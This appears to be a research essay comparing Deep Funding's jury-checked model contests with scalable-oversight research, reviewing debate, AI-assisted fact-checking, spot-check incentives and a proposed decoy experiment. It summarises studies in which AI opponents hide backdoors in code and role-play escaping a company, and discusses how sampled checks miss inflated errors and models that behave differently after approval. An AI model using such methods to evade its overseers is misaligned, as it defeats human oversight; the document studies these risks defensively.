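*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the problem of reliably supervising AI systems that may be more capable than the people checking them. The term can also refer to the simpler problem that an AI may produce more answers than anyone has time to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call the first problem "amplified oversight" to distinguish it from the second.

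Deep Funding's main difficulty is the number of judgments it needs. An Ethereum developer can usually say which of two libraries matters more to a project, but nobody has time to consider all 3,677 dependency weights in GG24. In the contest version, people check a small part of each model's work, and the organisers use the results to choose which model to trust with the rest. Researchers who want to supervise more capable AI also have to check a lot of machine output with little human judgment, so they could learn something from the pilots.

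### Mehta's argument about alignment

Mehta compares the method to a teacher who grades 100 of 1,000 assignments by hand, then lets the AI model that comes closest to those grades grade the rest. He would like companies to work the same way. Anyone could enter a model, executives would make some decisions themselves, and the models that best match those decisions would guide the rest. He fears that each company will otherwise have a single AI system, trained on its executives' data, that employees have to satisfy to get a promotion or a budget. Mehta argues that his approach would help with AI alignment, because only models that accurately predict their operators' decisions would gain any power.

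He uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of alignment, in which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition is about motives, but Deep Funding measures accuracy. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned but mistaken, and Deep Funding would rank it below any model that predicted oranges. A formula based on GitHub stars has no motives, yet it could win a contest if jurors happened to favour popular projects. An accurate predictor can also have bad motives, like a fraudster who predicts what a victim will decide.

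Christiano also expects an aligned AI to find out what the person wants, for example by asking whether they prefer apples or oranges when the answer matters enough. Allocator models can't ask the jurors anything, and their builders gain nothing by correcting a jury's mistake.

Mehta could reply that motives hardly matter in the contest. Builders submit a finished list of numbers, so a model can't behave well during the checks and differently afterwards. If the organisers choose the checks at random after the deadline, the sample gives a fair estimate of the list's average error, whoever made it and why. This is an advantage over supervising an AI agent that keeps acting after its supervisors have approved it. But the sample can still miss a few large errors. If a builder inflated ten of the 3,677 weights, 240 random checks would miss all ten about half the time.

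Mehta's company would also lose the advantage of a fixed list, because the chosen model would keep answering new questions. Its decisions might match the executives' on budgets but not on layoffs, either because the pattern it learned doesn't apply there or because its builder planned it that way. The executives could switch to a rival model, but only after noticing the problem. Agreement with past decisions is therefore useful evidence of how a model behaves on similar questions, but weak evidence of its goals.

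### What the pilots offer researchers

Deep Funding offers researchers several conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Builders compete for real prizes over months, and the GG24 results affect how $350,000 is divided. The organisers can test dozens of rival models on jury answers that the builders haven't seen. Builders also explain their methods in public, and *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* promises to share an expert committee's review of each entry. Some entrants probed the leaderboard on their own initiative and then described how they did it, so researchers have unstaged examples of gaming to study.

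The pilots are a poor test of oversight in other ways:

- *There is no ground truth.* If a model and the jury disagree about Solidity's value, nobody can look up the right answer.
- *The models aren't clearly more capable than the jurors.* Many jurors are experts on the software they judge, and what they lack is mostly time.
- *The models have little reason to deceive anyone.* A builder may want to cheat, but the model gains nothing from the prize or the grants.
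- *AI helps the jurors.* Because the jury app shows suggestions and pre-filled weights, a model that agrees with a juror may partly be agreeing with another AI.

Mehta has worked on related contests that avoid the first problem. In one, models estimated which crypto wallets belonged to bots, and the organisers compared the estimates with people's labels for more than 10,000 wallets. He also proposed a contest to predict which posts on X would receive a community note, a correction written by users. The organisers would know the outcome within about two days.

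### What oversight experiments have found

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies oversight as a game between an AI supervisor and an AI opponent that tries to get past it. In one game, the opponent hides a backdoor in a program and the supervisor looks for it. In another, the opponent plays an AI trying to escape from a company. The researchers also used the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer, and debate, in which a judge tries to pick the debater defending the right answer.

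They had many language models play both sides and used the results to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. If the supervisor's rating in a game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the supervisor wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent with a 400-point lead in general ability. A chess player with that lead would score about 10 points in 11 games on average.

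| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden backdoors | 10.0% |
| Escape role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. These estimates already assume that a chain of models can help, with each one supervising a slightly stronger one. They are extrapolated from lines fitted to simplified games in which the researchers told the opponents to misbehave.

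No one can calculate a similar success rate for Deep Funding, because no one knows when a bad list has passed review. Deep Funding also differs from weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues studied in 2023. In that approach, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, while Deep Funding's jury only helps choose among finished lists.

#### Helping people check facts

The experiment by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind is closer to what Deep Funding's jurors do. People and an AI judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The researchers already had a high-quality answer for each sentence, so they could measure how much each arrangement of people and AI helped.

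| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, one at a time | 75.1% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people voting on the 280 sentences it was least sure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing search results and quotations the AI had found | 91.3% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were more accurate than unaided people when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing people search results and quotations without a verdict raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not measurably lower it on sentences the AI had misjudged.

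By the last stage of the experiment, the participants had become more skilled. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate. Deep Funding's jury app shows a suggested choice with an explanation, which is close to that combination. Jurors who know Ethereum well may similarly gain little from suggestions, though the experiment didn't test experts.

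Sending people the cases where the AI was least sure could also work for Deep Funding. The organisers could ask jurors about the libraries the models disagree on most and use those answers directly in the weights. They would still need a separate random sample for scoring, because questions chosen this way would miss any mistake all the models share.

#### Letting AIs argue

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to let rival AIs direct a judge's attention. It shows that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate to decide correctly, even on a complex question. This kind of theory assumes there is a correct decision. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, represents human judgment as a function that gives each question a fixed answer, 0 or 1, but Deep Funding's jurors often disagree about the same pair.

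The evidence from human judges is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people. Each participant read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 over claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve with a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

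The result for debate is encouraging, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above guessing. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%, while letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing. Debate had inconsistent effects on weaker AI judges. It helped GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

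Jain and colleagues also showed people an argument for each answer, but they did no better than people who had no help. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges sided with what the paper calls the biased debater in 121 of 196 cases, and very few noticed any bias. Deep Funding's organisers could try showing jurors the case for each project instead of a single suggestion, but they should first test this on questions with known answers.

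### Paying people to evaluate carefully

Spot checks can also give people a reason to work carefully. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse this for students who grade one another's essays, some of which a teaching assistant also grades. A student earns more for agreeing with the assistant on a checked essay and gets a fixed reward for grading an unchecked one.

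Suppose careful work costs *c* per item, and a checked item earns *R* on average for careful work and *r* for a quick guess. Careful work pays if the chance of a check is at least

*c* / (*R* − *r*)

For example, a model builder might spend $2 worth of time studying a library and, if the jury checks that library, expect to earn $30 for a careful answer or $10 for a guess. The jury would have to check at least 10% of the libraries for the studying to be worthwhile.

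Peer prediction pays people for agreeing with one another on the unchecked items. Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the standard versions they examined, this never reduces the checking needed and can increase it. Students can agree by looking only at an essay's length. In the example, if every builder copies GitHub stars and one who departs from the others loses $5 on each unchecked library, the jury would have to check 28% of the libraries to make careful work worthwhile.

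The result favours Deep Funding's original contest, which pays builders only for matching the jury. The prediction market weakens this incentive a little, because a trader who sells before settlement profits from what other traders believe. If the organisers start paying jurors, they shouldn't pay them for agreeing with one another, since the easiest way to agree would be to follow the AI's suggestion. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) points out that peer prediction can save a lot of money where expert checks are expensive. That advantage matters little if everyone can see the same suggestion.

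The formula works only if careful answers earn more than easy ones when the jury checks them. The pre-filled weights may break that condition, because the GG24 entrants' own tests suggest that copying the AI's starting weights earns at least as much as studying the libraries. If so, no amount of checking will give builders a reason to study them. Asking maintainers to fill in blank tables would probably help more than asking them to complete more pre-filled ones.

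### An experiment for the next round

The organisers could turn part of a round into a proper test by adding known errors. A separate team would run the test so that the people choosing the winning model didn't know where the errors were.

1. *Add decoys.* The team picks 12 seed projects at random and adds to each one's list a library that its code never uses. Builders know that decoys exist but not where they are. A good model should give them almost nothing. With about 44 real dependencies per project, the 12 lists would have 540 entries.
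2. *Alter some models' lists.* The team copies the ten best entries and gives one or more decoys in each copy a large weight. The copies can't win prizes or affect grants.
3. *Question two groups of jurors.* Thirty paid jurors work without AI help, and another 30 see the app's usual suggestions. Each compares 16 random pairs of libraries from eight of the projects. Each also answers four questions that pit a decoy against a real dependency, and for the second group the AI suggests the decoy.
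4. *Vary the number of checks.* A computer repeatedly draws 60, 240 or all 480 of a group's random answers, and uses them to choose between each original list and its altered copy.
5. *Ask a slower jury.* Twelve experts each spend three hours on each of two projects, so that two people review every project independently. They read the code, fill in a blank table, and then judge the winning lists without knowing where they came from.

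If a copy inflates only one decoy in the eight sampled projects, 60 random answers would miss it 72% of the time. This falls to 26% with 240 answers and 7% with 480. The questions about decoys would give 120 answers from each group, usually enough to detect a rise from 10% to 25% in the share of jurors who choose the decoy.

The other four projects show whether a model that does well on the projects the jury checks also does well on those it doesn't. The slower jury reviews all 12, so it can compare the winning model's errors on these four with its errors on the rest.

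Giving the second jury more time may not be enough to make it a better standard, since kronosapiens found no such benefit in the early trial data. The experts therefore also need access to the code and a blank table. They should work alone and have their answers combined by vote, because discussion added little in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The original lists nearly always beat the altered ones with 60 answers, and the slower jury likes the winners | A few checks are enough for this kind of task |
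| The original lists win reliably only with 480 answers | The method works but saves less human time than its organisers hope |
| The winner does well in the eight sampled projects and badly in the other four | Agreement with the jury doesn't carry over to unchecked work |
| Jurors with AI suggestions choose many more decoys | The suggestions weaken the check and should go |
| The winners avoid the decoys, but the slower jury rejects their other weights | Quick comparisons don't capture considered judgment, and collecting more of them won't help |
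| The experts disagree with one another as much as ordinary jurors do | The experiment can measure only how well the method catches factual errors |

At two minutes per comparison, the two groups would need about 40 hours, and the slower jury would need another 72. Paying everyone $100 an hour would cost about $11,200, compared with the $80,000 planned for running GG24. Recruiting jurors might be harder than funding them, since GG24 had trouble finding them.

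The test would still lack a determined opponent. The organisers could offer a separate prize to any builder who gets a list with inflated decoys chosen and then explains how. They could then report how often oversight fails, as Engels and colleagues do for their games. But the deception would come from people, so a good result wouldn't show that the jury could catch a model pursuing aims of its own.

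Creating a gap in ability between jurors and the AI would be easier. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) mentions sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In this approach, non-experts supervise an AI that knows more than they do, and experts then grade the result. Deep Funding could recruit programmers who have never worked on Ethereum as jurors and have the maintainers grade the result. If the programmers' answers still picked out the lists that maintainers preferred, the round would provide some evidence about supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors.
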